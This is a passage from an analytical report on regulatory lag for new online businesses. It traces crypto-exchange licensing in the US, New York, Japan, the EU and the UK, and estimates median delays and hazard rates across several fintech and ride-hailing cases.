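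Guinness World Records' *First cryptocurrency exchange* gives the record to BitcoinMarket, which began operating on 17 March 2010. NewLibertyStandard had exchanged bitcoins for money since October 2009, but its founder set the price from typical electricity costs, so customers did not trade with one another. Counting from then would add five months to every delay below. BitcoinMarket led the market for about a year, until PayPal stopped serving it in June 2011 because of recurring fraud. The first American guidance on exchanges came 21 months later.

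### Three ways to classify an exchange

A customer sends the exchange money by bank transfer, sees a balance on the screen, and places an order, for example to buy one bitcoin for at most $300. The exchange's software keeps a list of open orders and matches this one with a customer willing to sell at that price. It adjusts both balances in the exchange's own records. Usually nothing changes on the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger, until somebody withdraws coins. Until then the exchange holds the private keys, the secret codes needed to spend the coins, and the customer has only a claim on the exchange.

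In stock markets, a broker takes the order, an exchange matches it, and other firms settle the trade and hold the shares. A crypto exchange typically does all of these jobs, so it partly resembles several licensed businesses.

A crypto exchange resembles a money transmitter because it takes dollars from a buyer and pays them to a seller. But most customers want to trade, and few think they are sending money to anyone.

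A crypto exchange also resembles a stock exchange, since it brings many buyers and sellers together. But securities law applies only if the thing traded is a security. American courts ask whether buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's efforts. Bitcoin fits this test poorly because it has no company behind it. Many later tokens fit better, because a company sold them to fund a project.

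If a crypto coin is neither money nor a security, an exchange looks more like a marketplace for stamps or gold coins, which needs no financial licence. This reading suited the exchanges best, and some governments shared it for several years.

### Money-transmitter rules in the United States

On 18 March 2013, three years and a day after BitcoinMarket opened, FinCEN (2013) issued guidance on how its existing rules applied to virtual currencies. It distinguished users, who obtain virtual currency to buy things, from exchangers, who trade it for money or other virtual currency as a business. Users had no duties under these rules, but exchangers were money transmitters unless an exemption applied, so they had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

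FinCEN presented the guidance as an interpretation of its existing rules. Since September 2011, those rules had covered the transmission of value that substitutes for currency, so the duty arguably applied from then at the latest. As with PayPal, the duty in legal theory existed before officials announced it.

Within two months, US authorities took action against Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. In May 2013 the Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant to seize money that Mt. Gox's American subsidiary held with a payment company, alleging that the subsidiary was an unregistered money transmitter. By August the department had seized about $5 million. Mt. Gox registered with FinCEN at the end of June, and eight months later it collapsed with most of its customers' bitcoins missing. Registration had given American officials a way to trace suspicious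 payments, but it had not required Mt. Gox to show that it still held what it owed.

Exchanges also needed licences in states whose laws treated them as money transmitters, and each state had to work out which businesses its law covered. In April 2014 the Texas Department of Banking decided that someone who sold bitcoin directly to a customer was not transmitting money, but that an exchange usually was if it held the buyer's dollars until the seller delivered the bitcoin.

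### New York's BitLicense

New York wrote a new licence instead. Its Department of Financial Services (DFS) had absorbed the banking department that once accused PayPal of illegal banking. According to CoinDesk's *New York Releases Final BitLicense*, the DFS began drafting the licence after concluding that existing state law did not suit the technology.

The DFS subpoenaed companies in the industry in 2013, announced that November that it was considering a "BitLicense", and held public hearings in January 2014. It published a proposal that July and took two rounds of comment on it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). Benjamin Lawsky, who headed the DFS, announced the final version on 3 June 2015, 19 months after the DFS said it was considering the license. A careful federal rule takes about as long, and most of the lag had passed before the rulemaking started.

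The regulation applied to firms that transmitted, issued, held, bought or sold virtual currency in New York or for its residents. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, compared the oversight to that of banks and securities broker-dealers. Firms had objected that they might need the DFS's approval for every software update and round of venture capital, and Lawsky confirmed that they would not. The industry won few other concessions. Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Announces Final BitLicense Regulations for Virtual Currency Businesses* (2015) describes the final text as essentially the same as the February 2015 draft.

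Pryor Cashman's *DFS Adopts BitLicense* explains that the rule took effect only when the State Register published it later in June. Firms already trading at that point had 45 days to apply, and those that applied could continue while the DFS considered their applications. Some, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead.

Approvals were slow. Circle, a payments company, received the first BitLicense in September 2015. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, waited until January 2017, and the DFS granted only about five in the first three years. It let in slightly more firms than that, because some became trust companies instead. The DFS chartered the exchange itBit as a trust company under older banking law in May 2015, a month before it finished the BitLicense rules, and chartered Gemini in October. New York could thus license an exchange under existing law if the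 exchange was willing to become a trust company.

Other states did not copy New York as they had copied Colorado on ride-hailing. California, for example, passed a comparable licensing law only in October 2023. Crypto firms, unlike ride-hailing companies, had little reason to ask other legislatures for such a law.

### Mt. Gox and Japan's law

The American programmer Jed McCaleb opened Mt. Gox in July 2010, using a web address he had bought for a site to trade game cards. In March 2011 he sold the exchange to Mark Karpelès, a French developer living in Japan. Thefts from customers' accounts began that June, and a hacker briefly pushed the displayed price of a bitcoin down to one cent. The exchange kept growing, and by 2013 it handled more than 70 per cent of bitcoin trades worldwide.

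On 7 February 2014 Mt. Gox stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoins, blaming a software flaw. It took its website offline on 24 February and filed for bankruptcy protection in Tokyo four days later. Almost 750,000 of its customers' bitcoins were missing, along with about 100,000 of its own. Together they were worth around $473 million and made up about 7 per cent of all bitcoins in existence. In March the company found about 200,000 of them in an old digital wallet. The security firm WizSec later concluded that thieves had taken most or all of the missing coins gradually, starting in late 2011. Regular checks of customers' balances against the coins in storage could have exposed the loss more than two years earlier, but no Japanese law required them.

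The Japanese government's first response, in March 2014, was a cabinet statement that bitcoin was neither a currency nor a security under existing law, which left no regulator clearly in charge. That June, the ruling party decided not to regulate bitcoin for the time being and to let the industry supervise itself. In February 2017, *Publication of the Draft of Cabinet Office Ordinance* (Totsuka, Kawai and Hayashi, 2017) still described the legal position of virtual currencies as "not entirely clear".

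International pressure came a year after the ruling party's decision. In June 2015 the G7 leaders promised "appropriate regulation of virtual currencies". The same month the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, advised countries to register or license businesses that exchange virtual currency for ordinary money. Japan's parliament amended the Payment Services Act on 25 May 2016, and the government promulgated the change on 3 June (Kuribayashi and Saito, 2016, *The Amendment to the Banking Law and other related laws*). The licensing requirement took effect on 1 April 2017.

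Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Examination of the Regulatory Systems Related to Cryptoassets* (2025) attributes Japan's law to both international demands and the failure of exchanges in Japan. The law is often described as the result of Mt. Gox, but the timing fits both causes. The statute came two years and three months after the bankruptcy, and less than a year after the G7 and FATF statements. Each cause probably shaped a different part of the law. The FATF was concerned with identity checks and criminal money, while the rule that exchanges must keep customers' assets separate from their own addresses what went wrong at Mt. Gox.

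The new regime required registration, but this involved far more than the form that exchanges filed with FinCEN. Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Details of Screening for New Registration Application* (2017) sets out what officials checked. An exchange needed:

- at least 10 million yen of capital, and net assets that were not negative;
- clear separation between its own money and coins and those of its customers, with a way to tell at once which customer owned what;
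- a system for warning customers that virtual currency is not legal tender and can lose value;
- controls on the risk of computer failures and attacks, overseen by its board;
- an office in Japan and a representative living there, if it was a foreign company.

Japanese officials typically spent three to four months on preliminary discussions with an applicant and another one to two months on the formal application. They registered the first 11 exchanges on 29 September 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Japan Issues Licenses for 11 Bitcoin Exchanges* (2017). They were still examining another 19 applicants at the time.

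Exchanges that were trading before April 2017 could keep operating while the agency considered their applications, as long as they applied by the end of September. Coincheck, one of these exchanges, was still unregistered in January 2018, nine months after the licence requirement took effect. That month, while its application was pending, hackers stole tokens worth about 58 billion yen (more than $500 million) from it.

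After this and other thefts, parliament tightened the law in 2019, effective May 2020. Exchanges generally had to keep customers' coins offline, follow advertising rules, and tell the agency before listing a new coin, when previously they could report it afterwards. The amendments also banned price manipulation. The agency had decided in 2018 not to prohibit insider trading because it could not clearly define which acts the law should forbid.

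By January 2025 Japanese exchanges had more than 12 million accounts, and the agency thought that people mostly held crypto as an investment, but a payments law still governed the exchanges. AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 parliament moved crypto out of the Payment Services Act and designated it as a financial asset, subject to insider-trading rules. This was the second time in ten years that Japan had reclassified the business. The maximum prison term for running an unregistered exchange will rise from three years to ten, according to 蕃新聞's *日本國會通過法案，將加密貨幣歸類為金融商品* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Existing exchanges will have to apply for registration again within six months of the law taking effect, which the government expects in the 2027 financial year.

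### The European Union

In December 2013, ten weeks before Mt. Gox stopped trading, the European Banking Authority warned consumers that no specific EU rules would protect them if an exchange failed. The EU's first legislation on exchanges was about money laundering. The Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, adopted in May 2018, required member states to register exchanges that traded virtual currency for ordinary money and firms that held customers' private keys. Member states had until 10 January 2020 to comply, nearly ten years after BitcoinMarket opened.

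Some countries had gone further on their own. By 2013, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, considered bitcoin a "unit of account", an existing category of financial instrument, so commercial trading platforms needed its permission. This gave Germany a licence requirement years before its neighbours. In September 2018, a Berlin appeal court rejected BaFin's interpretation and acquitted a man who had run a platform without permission. Germany then added crypto assets to its statutory list of financial instruments from January 2020.

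The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and the EU adopted it in May 2023. It came into force on 29 June 2023, according to Herrington Carmichael's *From Experimental to Established*, but exchanges did not need a MiCA licence until 30 December 2024. MiCA sets rules on capital, management, complaints, conflicts of interest and the custody of customers' coins. A licence from one member state is valid in all of them, which made it more attractive than 27 separate registrations. The Dutch regulator granted several licences on the first day.

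Member states could let firms that were already trading lawfully continue without a MiCA licence until as late as 1 July 2026, though some chose a shorter period. That date is 18 months after the licensing requirement began and more than 16 years after the first exchange opened.

### The United Kingdom

The UK introduced its registration duty on the EU deadline in January 2020, because it was implementing the same directive just before it left the EU. The FCA had said in guidance the previous July that tokens such as bitcoin were outside its regulatory perimeter. Exchanges therefore had to register with the FCA for money-laundering checks even though the FCA held that most of their business was not a regulated activity. The registration was demanding, and the FCA approved only a small minority of the early applicants.

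According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Cryptoassets) Regulations* (2025), the government first dealt with the risks it considered most pressing, which were financial crime and misleading advertisements. From October 2023, crypto advertisements had to be fair, clear and not misleading, but most crypto activities remained outside the wider rules on how firms treat customers and how much capital they hold. The Treasury published its plan for those rules in the same month.

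Ministers made the order, HM Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Cryptoassets) Regulations 2026* (2026), in February 2026. In it, the Treasury gave its opinion that previously unregulated activities would become regulated. This is reclassification by creating a new category, as in Ferrant's second outcome. Running a trading platform, dealing in crypto, arranging deals, and holding coins for customers all become regulated activities. A foreign exchange that deals directly with British consumers will need authorisation, but one that serves only institutions generally will not.

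The FCA published its final rules on 30 June 2026 and began taking applications on 30 September. The regime is due to start on 25 October 2027, 20 months after the order. Firms that want authorisation by that date must apply by 28 February 2027, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Firms already on the money-laundering register will also have to apply, but once authorised they will not need to register separately.

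### No federal licence in the United States

The United States was the first of these governments to cover exchanges with money-laundering rules, but it has no federal licence written for them. Two agencies share the relevant powers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has treated bitcoin as a commodity since 2015. It licenses markets in futures, which are contracts for later delivery, but its power over trading in the coins themselves is limited to pursuing fraud and manipulation. The SEC licenses exchanges that trade securities, and in July 2017 it warned that these included platforms trading tokens that met the legal test for a security.

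The SEC argued that an existing licence applied to much of the business. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. Coinbase replied that the tokens it listed were not securities. The SEC dropped the case in February 2025, after a change of leadership, so no court made a final ruling on the question.

Congress has legislated on only one part of the market. The GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025, covers firms that issue stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The day before, the House of Representatives had passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would cover exchanges. It would divide oversight between the two agencies according to the nature of a token and the maturity of its blockchain. Digital commodity exchanges, brokers and dealers would each have their own registration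 regime, according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment.

The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, which PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called a major setback for the industry. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. Much of the industry wants the law because uncertainty has led to lawsuits and leaves the risk that the next SEC chair will revive the old view. The state ride-hailing laws that passed quickly also had industry support, but such support does not guarantee that Congress will act quickly.

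### Registration and full licensing compared

An exchange on an anti-money-laundering register must identify its customers and report suspicious payments, and officials know who runs it. A full conduct licence also covers the exchange's finances, its treatment of customers and the safety of their assets. The distinction is clearest in the United States. It is less clear in the UK, where the FCA vetted applicants for the register closely, and in Japan, where a single registration covered both sets of requirements from the start.

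The table gives the two duties separate rows where they arrived separately. All delays run from the opening of BitcoinMarket in March 2010.

| Jurisdiction and duty | Official position | Rule adopted | Licence duty | First licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, money-laundering registration | March 2013 (3 years) | July 2011, general rule (1 year 4 months) | By September 2011, in legal theory (at most 1 year 6 months) | None; registration is a filing |
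| US federal, conduct licence | July 2017, on tokens that are securities (7 years 4 months) | None by September 2026 | None by September 2026 (at least 16 years 6 months) | None |
| New York, conduct licence | November 2013 (3 years 8 months) | June 2015 (5 years 3 months) | June 2015 (5 years 3 months) | September 2015 (5 years 6 months) |
| Japan, both in one registration | March 2014 (4 years) | May 2016 (6 years 2 months) | April 2017 (7 years) | September 2017 (7 years 6 months) |
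| EU, money-laundering registration | December 2013 (3 years 9 months) | May 2018 (8 years 2 months) | January 2020 (9 years 10 months) | Varies by country |
| EU, conduct licence | December 2013 (3 years 9 months) | May 2023 (13 years 2 months) | December 2024 (14 years 9 months); July 2026 at the latest for existing firms (16 years 4 months) | December 2024 (14 years 9 months) |
| UK, money-laundering registration | July 2019 (9 years 4 months) | December 2019 (9 years 9 months) | January 2020 (9 years 10 months) | August 2020 (10 years 5 months) |
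| UK, conduct licence | July 2019 (9 years 4 months) | February 2026 (15 years 11 months) | October 2027, expected (17 years 7 months) | None before applications opened in September 2026 |

Conduct licensing follows registration by almost five years in the EU and, if the timetable holds, by nearly eight in the UK. A duty to register counts as a licence duty here, so the British lag is nine years and ten months. The start of conduct licensing instead marks when customers gain protection from a badly run exchange. If only conduct licences counted, the UK would be recorded as censored (not yet licensed) in December 2026, although British exchanges have needed official approval for almost seven years.

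The registration dates are also less independent than they look. The EU and UK rows record one directive, and its drafters were responding to the same international standards that influenced Japan. Counting the dates as separate observations would make a delay of about ten years look better established than it is. The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting point. Japan's lag is six years and one month if measured from March 2011, when Mt. Gox moved to an office in Japan.

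## Base rates from the five cases

The five histories cover different countries and measure delays from different starting points, so they don't directly give a typical delay. The table below counts every delay for a business from a single emergence date. "Anywhere" means the earliest date in any jurisdiction the histories cover. "Censored" marks a duty that had not arrived by December 2026. Registration counts as a licence duty, as it did for crypto exchanges.

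| | Payments | Insurance comparison | Robo-advice | Ride-hailing | Crypto exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence date | October 1999 | 2002 | 2010 | Mid-2010 | March 2010 |
| Official position, anywhere | 1998 (before launch) | May 2008 (6 years) | December 2002 (before launch) | October 2010 (under 6 months) | March 2013 (3 years) |
| First rule made after launch, anywhere | September 2000 (11 months) | December 2002 (under 1 year) | None needed | September 2013 (3 years) | July 2011 (1 year 4 months) |
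| First licence duty to begin after launch, anywhere | End of 2001 (2 years 2 months) | January 2005 (2 to 3 years) | None needed | September 2013 (3 years) | September 2011 (1 year 6 months) |
| First licence, anywhere | By March 2002 (at most 2 years 5 months) | By May 2008 (at most 6 years) | 2009 (before launch) | May 2012 (2 years) | May 2015 (5 years 2 months) |
| First-mover lag, counting older laws | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero | At most 1 year 6 months |
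| UK lag | 2 years 6 months | 2 to 3 years | Zero | Zero | 9 years 10 months; conduct licence at least 16 years 8 months (censored) |
| EU lag | 2 years 6 months | 2 to 3 years | Zero | Left to member states | 9 years 10 months; conduct licence 14 years 9 months |
| US federal lag | 2 years 2 months | Left to the states | Zero | Left to the states | At most 1 year 6 months; conduct licence at least 16 years 8 months (censored) |

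The medians below exclude entries where the EU or the US federal government left regulation of a trade to its states. Counting those entries as censored would mistake a division of powers for delay.

| Kind of lag | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official position | 5 | Under 6 months | Before launch to 6 years |
| First rule made after launch | 4 | About 1 year | Under 1 year to 3 years |
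| First duty to begin after launch | 4 | About 2 years 4 months | 1 year 6 months to 3 years |
| First licence | 5 | At most 2 years 5 months | Before launch to 6 years |
| First-mover lag, counting older laws | 5 | Zero | Zero to 1 year 6 months |
| UK | 5 | About 2 years 6 months | Zero to 9 years 10 months |
| EU | 4 | About 2 years 6 months | Zero to 9 years 10 months |
| US federal | 3 | At most 1 year 6 months | Zero to 2 years 2 months |

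The first-mover median is zero because, for four of the five businesses, at least one government already had a statute that covered the activity. The median is therefore nearly useless for forecasting when a government will write new rules. The delay to the first duty that began after launch, a little over two years, is more informative.

The UK and EU rows agree largely because Britain took its e-money, insurance and money-laundering duties from EU directives. The American median is low because FinCEN's registration is only a filing.

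### Cases that have not finished

A censored case gives only a minimum lag, so it can't be included in an average, but the median can still be found if the cases can be put in order. If the UK's crypto lag is measured to the conduct licence, it rises from 9 years 10 months to at least 16 years 8 months, but it remains the longest of the five, so the median doesn't change. The case would remain censored despite the planned start in October 2027, because governments sometimes postpone such dates.

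Medians of five cases discard a lot of information, however. A hazard rate uses all the waiting time, including waits that have not ended. It is the chance per year that a licence duty arrives, if it has not arrived already. If that rate is constant at λ, the probability that a business is still free of the duty after t years is e^(−λt), and the probability that the duty has arrived is 1 − e^(−λt).

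The best estimate of λ is the value that makes the observed history most probable. A case that ended in a licence duty after t years contributes a factor of λe^(−λt) to that probability, and a case still open after t years contributes e^(−λt). With d licence duties and T total years of waiting across all cases, the product is λ^d × e^(−λT), which is largest when λ = d/T.

The UK provides the most usable numbers. Its histories include eight separate businesses, because payments and price comparison each split into several. Older law covered three of them from the start: credit comparison, robo-advice and ride-hailing in London. Those three have no waiting time to measure, so they belong in a separate figure, the share of businesses covered at launch (three in eight). The other five waited:

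- electronic money, 2.5 years;
- insurance comparison, about 2.5 years;
- payment initiation, about 12.5 years, counted from Sofort's opening in Germany;
- crypto exchanges, 9.8 years to registration;
- energy comparison, at least 26 years and still waiting.

That makes four duties in 53.3 years of exposure, so λ is 4/53.3, or 0.075 a year. The chance of a duty is 1 − e^(−0.375), about 31 per cent, within five years and 53 per cent within ten. Dropping energy comparison because it is unfinished would leave four duties in 27.3 years, which would nearly double the estimated rate, to 0.146, and raise the five-year chance to 52 per cent.

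### Why somebody always seems to act early

Suppose k countries face the same business, act independently, and have the same hazard rate λ. The chance that a given country has not acted by year t is e^(−λt), so the chance that none has acted is e^(−kλt). The wait for the first country to act therefore has a hazard rate of kλ and averages 1/(kλ) years. If the countries have different rates, the combined rate is their sum.

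At the British rate of 0.075 a year, a country takes 13.3 years on average to act. With two countries at that rate, the first acts after an average of 6.7 years, and with ten, after 1.3 years, though no individual country acts any faster.

A first-mover lag therefore indicates when a business will first need a licence somewhere, which matters to a company planning a worldwide launch or a regulator looking for a model to copy. It is a poor guide to when a given country will act. For crypto exchanges, American registration requirements arrived within 18 months, while British ones took nearly ten years.

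Countries pay attention to one another, which weakens the effect. The four first duties that began after launch took 2.35 years on average. If countries acted independently at the British rate, the first of about six would take that long, although nearly 200 countries could have acted. The figure of six is rough because it rests on four cases and on the countries in the histories. But a low number makes sense because EU members implement the same directives and many governments follow the same money-laundering standards. Drafting also takes time, so the first country's delay cannot approach zero, however many countries there are, unless an older law applies.

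### A survival curve from fifty states

Of the five businesses, only ride-hailing has enough jurisdictions to check whether the hazard, the rate at which waiting jurisdictions license, is constant. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of jurisdictions still waiting at each point without assuming anything about the hazard. It is calculated by multiplying the shares of waiting jurisdictions that did not license in each period up to that point. A jurisdiction that had not licensed when observation stopped is censored, which means it counts as waiting until then and is left out afterward.

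The period measured here starts in mid-2012, when the companies began offering rides in drivers' own cars, because most of the state laws addressed that service. Xconomy counted three states with rules in 2014 (*Battle to Regulate Uber, Lyft Moves From City Halls to State Capitols*, 2015). Rosebrook counted 26 by the end of 2015 and another 14 during 2016, and the Texas A&M Transportation Institute counted 48 by June 2017. At the end of 2018, Oregon was the only state without rules.

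| Period | States waiting at the start | Adopted a rule | Share that kept waiting | Kaplan–Meier estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012 to December 2014 | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2015 | 47 | 23 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 2016 | 24 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| January to June 2017 | 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| July 2017 to December 2018 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Half the states had a rule by the second half of 2015, a little over three years after the start date. Xconomy found that 15 governors had signed bills by mid-May that year, which would bring the total to about 18, still short of half. Mississippi and West Virginia became the 30th and 31st states with a rule in April 2016, according to R Street Institute's *Mississippi and West Virginia governors both sign ridesharing laws*, which fits the other counts.

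The hazard was far from constant. Three of the 50 states acted in the first two and a half years, about half of the remaining states acted in 2015, and eight of the last ten acted in the first six months of 2017. A constant rate fitted to the whole period would be 49 laws in roughly 180 state-years, or 0.27 per state per year. At that rate, about 21 states would have acted by mid-2014, when only two had. A constant hazard can therefore overstate the early chance of a rule and understate the later chance, at least where jurisdictions copy one another.

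The curve depends on what counts as a rule. By Goodin and Moran's count, at most 24 states required a permit in May 2016, so the median wait for a permit requirement was about four years.

Later counts differ by a few states for the same reason. National Academies Press' *State TNC Statutes and Regulations* lists laws in 48 states at the end of 2017 but marks seven as covering only insurance, leaving 41. One of the seven is Alabama, which passed an insurance law in 2016. When its full licensing law took effect in July 2018, Insurance Journal's *Alabama Ridesharing Law Now in Effect* (2018) called Alabama the 45th state to legislate. OnLabor also counts 45 states with laws that go beyond insurance. Most of the gap between 41 and 45 probably comes from how the sources classified borderline states such as Texas, which the National Academies list marks as mostly insurance-only despite its broader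 2017 law.

Counting from Uber's opening in 2010 adds two years to every figure. The local launch dates that Deerfield and Elert used are better starting points, because a state has nothing to license until ride-hailing arrives.

If the states had decided independently, the standard error on the estimate for the end of 2015 would be about 7 percentage points. But many passed versions of the same model bill, so the 50 laws carry much less information than 50 independent decisions would.

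The date of the first licence is also a poor guide to when California brought the larger companies under its 2013 rules. In March 2014 the first permit went to Summon, a small company formerly called InstantCab, which had finished its paperwork while the CPUC was still working through the other applications (CPUC 2014).

### Other dates and other cases

Moving the start dates changes the range much more than the median. If payments began with First Virtual in 1994, crypto exchanges with NewLibertyStandard in October 2009, and ride-hailing in mid-2012, the first duties to begin after launch came about 7 years, 1 year 11 months, and 1 year 3 months later, respectively. The delay for insurance comparison stays the same. The median of the four delays falls only from 2 years 4 months to about 2 years 2 months, but the longest delay more than doubles.

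Excluding robo-advisers, whose registration nobody disputed, leaves the UK median at 2.5 years and raises the average of the five British cases from 3.0 to 3.7 years. Excluding London's ride-hailing licence as well raises the average to 4.9 years.

Adding cases has a larger effect. Three businesses outside the five are close relatives.

Peer-to-peer lending sites match people who want to lend with people who want to borrow. Zopa opened the first in the UK in March 2005, and running such a platform became a regulated activity in April 2014, nine years and one month later. Before then, the sites needed an ordinary consumer credit licence, so the lag was zero if that licence counts. But it protected borrowers and did little for the people lending their savings.

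Buy-now-pay-later firms let online shoppers split a payment into instalments. UK credit law exempted interest-free loans repaid within 12 months, and the firms built their product to fit the exemption. Klarna began offering it to British shoppers in about 2014. Under an order made in July 2025, the firms need a licence from 15 July 2026, about 12 years after Klarna's UK launch.

Crowdfunding sites raise loans or investment for businesses from large numbers of people. Funding Circle opened in London in August 2010, and 11 years and three months passed before the EU's regulation on crowdfunding applied, in November 2021. Several member states wrote their own rules in the meantime.

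The two British additions bring the UK total to ten businesses. Older law covered three, two waited about two and a half years, and the other five waited nine years or more. The median is about six years, but none of the ten waited between three and nine years. Instead of quoting the median, a forecaster would do better to separate businesses that an older law or a directive already under way happened to cover from those that needed a law of their own.

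Adding only crowdfunding leaves the EU median at two and a half years. Also counting payment initiation as a separate business raises it to about six years.

The next table shows how the British hazard rate responds to these choices. It excludes the three businesses covered at launch.

| Version | Duties | Years of exposure | Rate per year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
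| Five businesses that waited | 4 | 53.3 | 0.075 | 31% | 53% |
| Energy comparison dropped | 4 | 27.3 | 0.146 | 52% | 77% |
| Payments counted from 1994 | 4 | 58.3 | 0.069 | 29% | 50% |
| Crypto counted to the conduct licence (censored) | 3 | 60.2 | 0.050 | 22% | 39% |
| Peer-to-peer lending and buy-now-pay-later added | 6 | 74.4 | 0.081 | 33% | 55% |
| As above, plus three invented businesses unlicensed for 20 years each | 6 | 134.4 | 0.045 | 20% | 36% |

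In the fifth version of the model, three of ten businesses are covered at launch and the rest face a constant rate of 0.081 a year, so the model predicts that 53 per cent will need a licence within five years and 69 per cent within ten. The actual figures are five in ten and seven in ten. The agreement is partly luck, because a constant rate would put some delays between three and nine years, where none of the actual delays fell.

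### The businesses nobody licensed

All five businesses are famous because governments eventually regulated them. Nobody would write the regulatory history of a business that connected customers with suppliers for 20 years and never needed a licence, such as a UK site that compares flights or electronics. Adding three such cases, as in the last row of the table, cuts the ten-year chance from 55 to 36 per cent. Three is an arbitrary number and could easily be too low.

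Energy comparison entered the set only because the same websites sell insurance, which suggests that a wider search would find more censored cases. Collections of rules do not help find them. Digital Policy Alert, for example, lists registration and licensing requirements for online businesses in many countries, from Chinese game licences to French rules for crypto firms, but it leaves out businesses that have no such requirement.

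Short-term rentals better show what a less selected case looks like. Airbnb began in 2007, and only 22 states had laws on short-term rentals by the end of 2018. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of states still without a law was 0.56 after 11 years, against 0.02 for ride-hailing after six and a half. The median wait for short-term rentals had therefore not been reached. Even the count of 22 overstates how far states had licensed the business, since many of the laws only extended hotel taxes to short lets, and nine limited what cities could do. Florida's, the earliest, barred cities in 2011 from banning such rentals.

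American licensing would look much slower if the five cases included short-term rentals instead of ride-hailing. The two businesses opened within a few years of each other, and nothing in Rosebrook's comparison suggests that either is the more natural choice for a reference class.

### Have the delays become shorter?

The dates do not show that regulators have learned from earlier cases and now respond sooner. The first duty to begin after launch took 2 years 2 months for payments (1999), 2 to 3 years for insurance comparison (2002), 1 year 6 months for crypto exchanges (2010), and 3 years for ride-hailing (2010). Three of the five businesses opened in 2010, so there is little variation in start dates from which to estimate a trend.

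The longer British list shows no clearer trend. Among businesses that opened by 2002 and had to wait, two duties arrived in 31 years of exposure, a rate of 0.065 a year. Among those that opened from 2005 onwards, four arrived in 43.4 years, a rate of 0.092, which looks like modest acceleration. But the direction of the trend depends on energy comparison, which still has no duty. Without it, the earlier rate becomes 0.4, and regulators appear to have become four times slower.

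Comparing only completed cases would make regulators seem to have sped up, whether or not they had. A business that opened in 2020 can be among those cases only if regulators required a licence in less than seven years, because a longer delay would not have ended by December 2026.

### How wide the uncertainty is

With five independent cases, there is a 15 in 16 chance that the true median of the class they came from lies between the smallest and largest values. This holds for a distribution of any shape, because the interval misses the median only if all five cases fall on the same side of it. For the UK, the median of the five cases is two and a half years, but the interval runs from zero to almost ten years.

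The hazard rate is also uncertain. Six duties in 74.4 years give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.175 a year. That puts the chance of a duty between 14 and 58 per cent within five years, and between 26 and 83 per cent within ten. The share of businesses covered at launch was three in ten, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

These intervals are too narrow because they assume independent cases and a fair sample. The same Treasury and financial regulator handled most of the British businesses, and four of the duties came from EU directives. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the end point. For crypto, counting the conduct licence instead of registration lowered the estimated rate by a third.

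If the Energy Independence Bill passes and comparison sites must register from the end of 2028, the British list will have seven duties in about 76 years of exposure, and the ten-year chance will rise from 55 to 60 per cent.

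## What made regulators faster or slower

The British waits ranged from zero to at least 26 years. Officials are usually fairly quick once they begin writing a rule, so most of the difference comes from the time before anyone in government has decided to act.

### How long a rule takes once officials start

The table splits six of the waits into stages. For British crypto, the "proposal" is the Treasury's October 2023 plan, and for California it is the opening of the rulemaking.

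| Rule | Launch to proposal | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to licence duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, payment initiation | About 8 years | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 2 months |
| EU, crypto conduct licence | 10 years 6 months | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 7 months |
| UK, crypto conduct licence | 13 years 7 months | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months (expected) |
| New York, BitLicense | 4 years 4 months | 11 months | Under a month |
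| California, ride-hailing permit | About 2 years 6 months | 9 months | None |
| China, payment companies | 6 months | 5 years | 3 months |

In the first five rows, between two-thirds and five-sixths of the wait came before the proposal. China is the exception, because its central bank drafted its rules early and finished them late.

American research mostly covers the time from proposal to final rule. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* found that until 1975 the Interior Department finalised about 90 per cent of its successful proposals within a year. From 1976 to 1990 it finalised about 65 per cent within a year and took two years to reach 90 per cent. Fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years. These figures leave out the proposals that the department never finalised, roughly one in eight.

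Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee also studied rules across the federal government. According to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*, they found that the median time from proposal to final rule was 12 months, the mean was 18 months, and about one rule in ten took more than three years. The median was 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and three months at the agency that regulates fisheries.

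Rules with large economic effects take longer on average. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (Public Citizen, 2016) gives a mean of 2.4 years for such rules, compared with the Cato Institute's median of 13 months. Part of the gap arises because very slow rules raise a mean more than a median, and 11 per cent of the rules in Cato's sample took more than five years. Each organisation also chose the figure that suits its politics, since Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and Cato thinks agencies regulate too readily.

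Public Citizen found that rules took 4.4 years when the agency first published an advance notice asking for views. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that nobody can tell whether the extra step causes the delay or agencies use it for the hardest rules. The same doubt applies to most comparisons of procedures.

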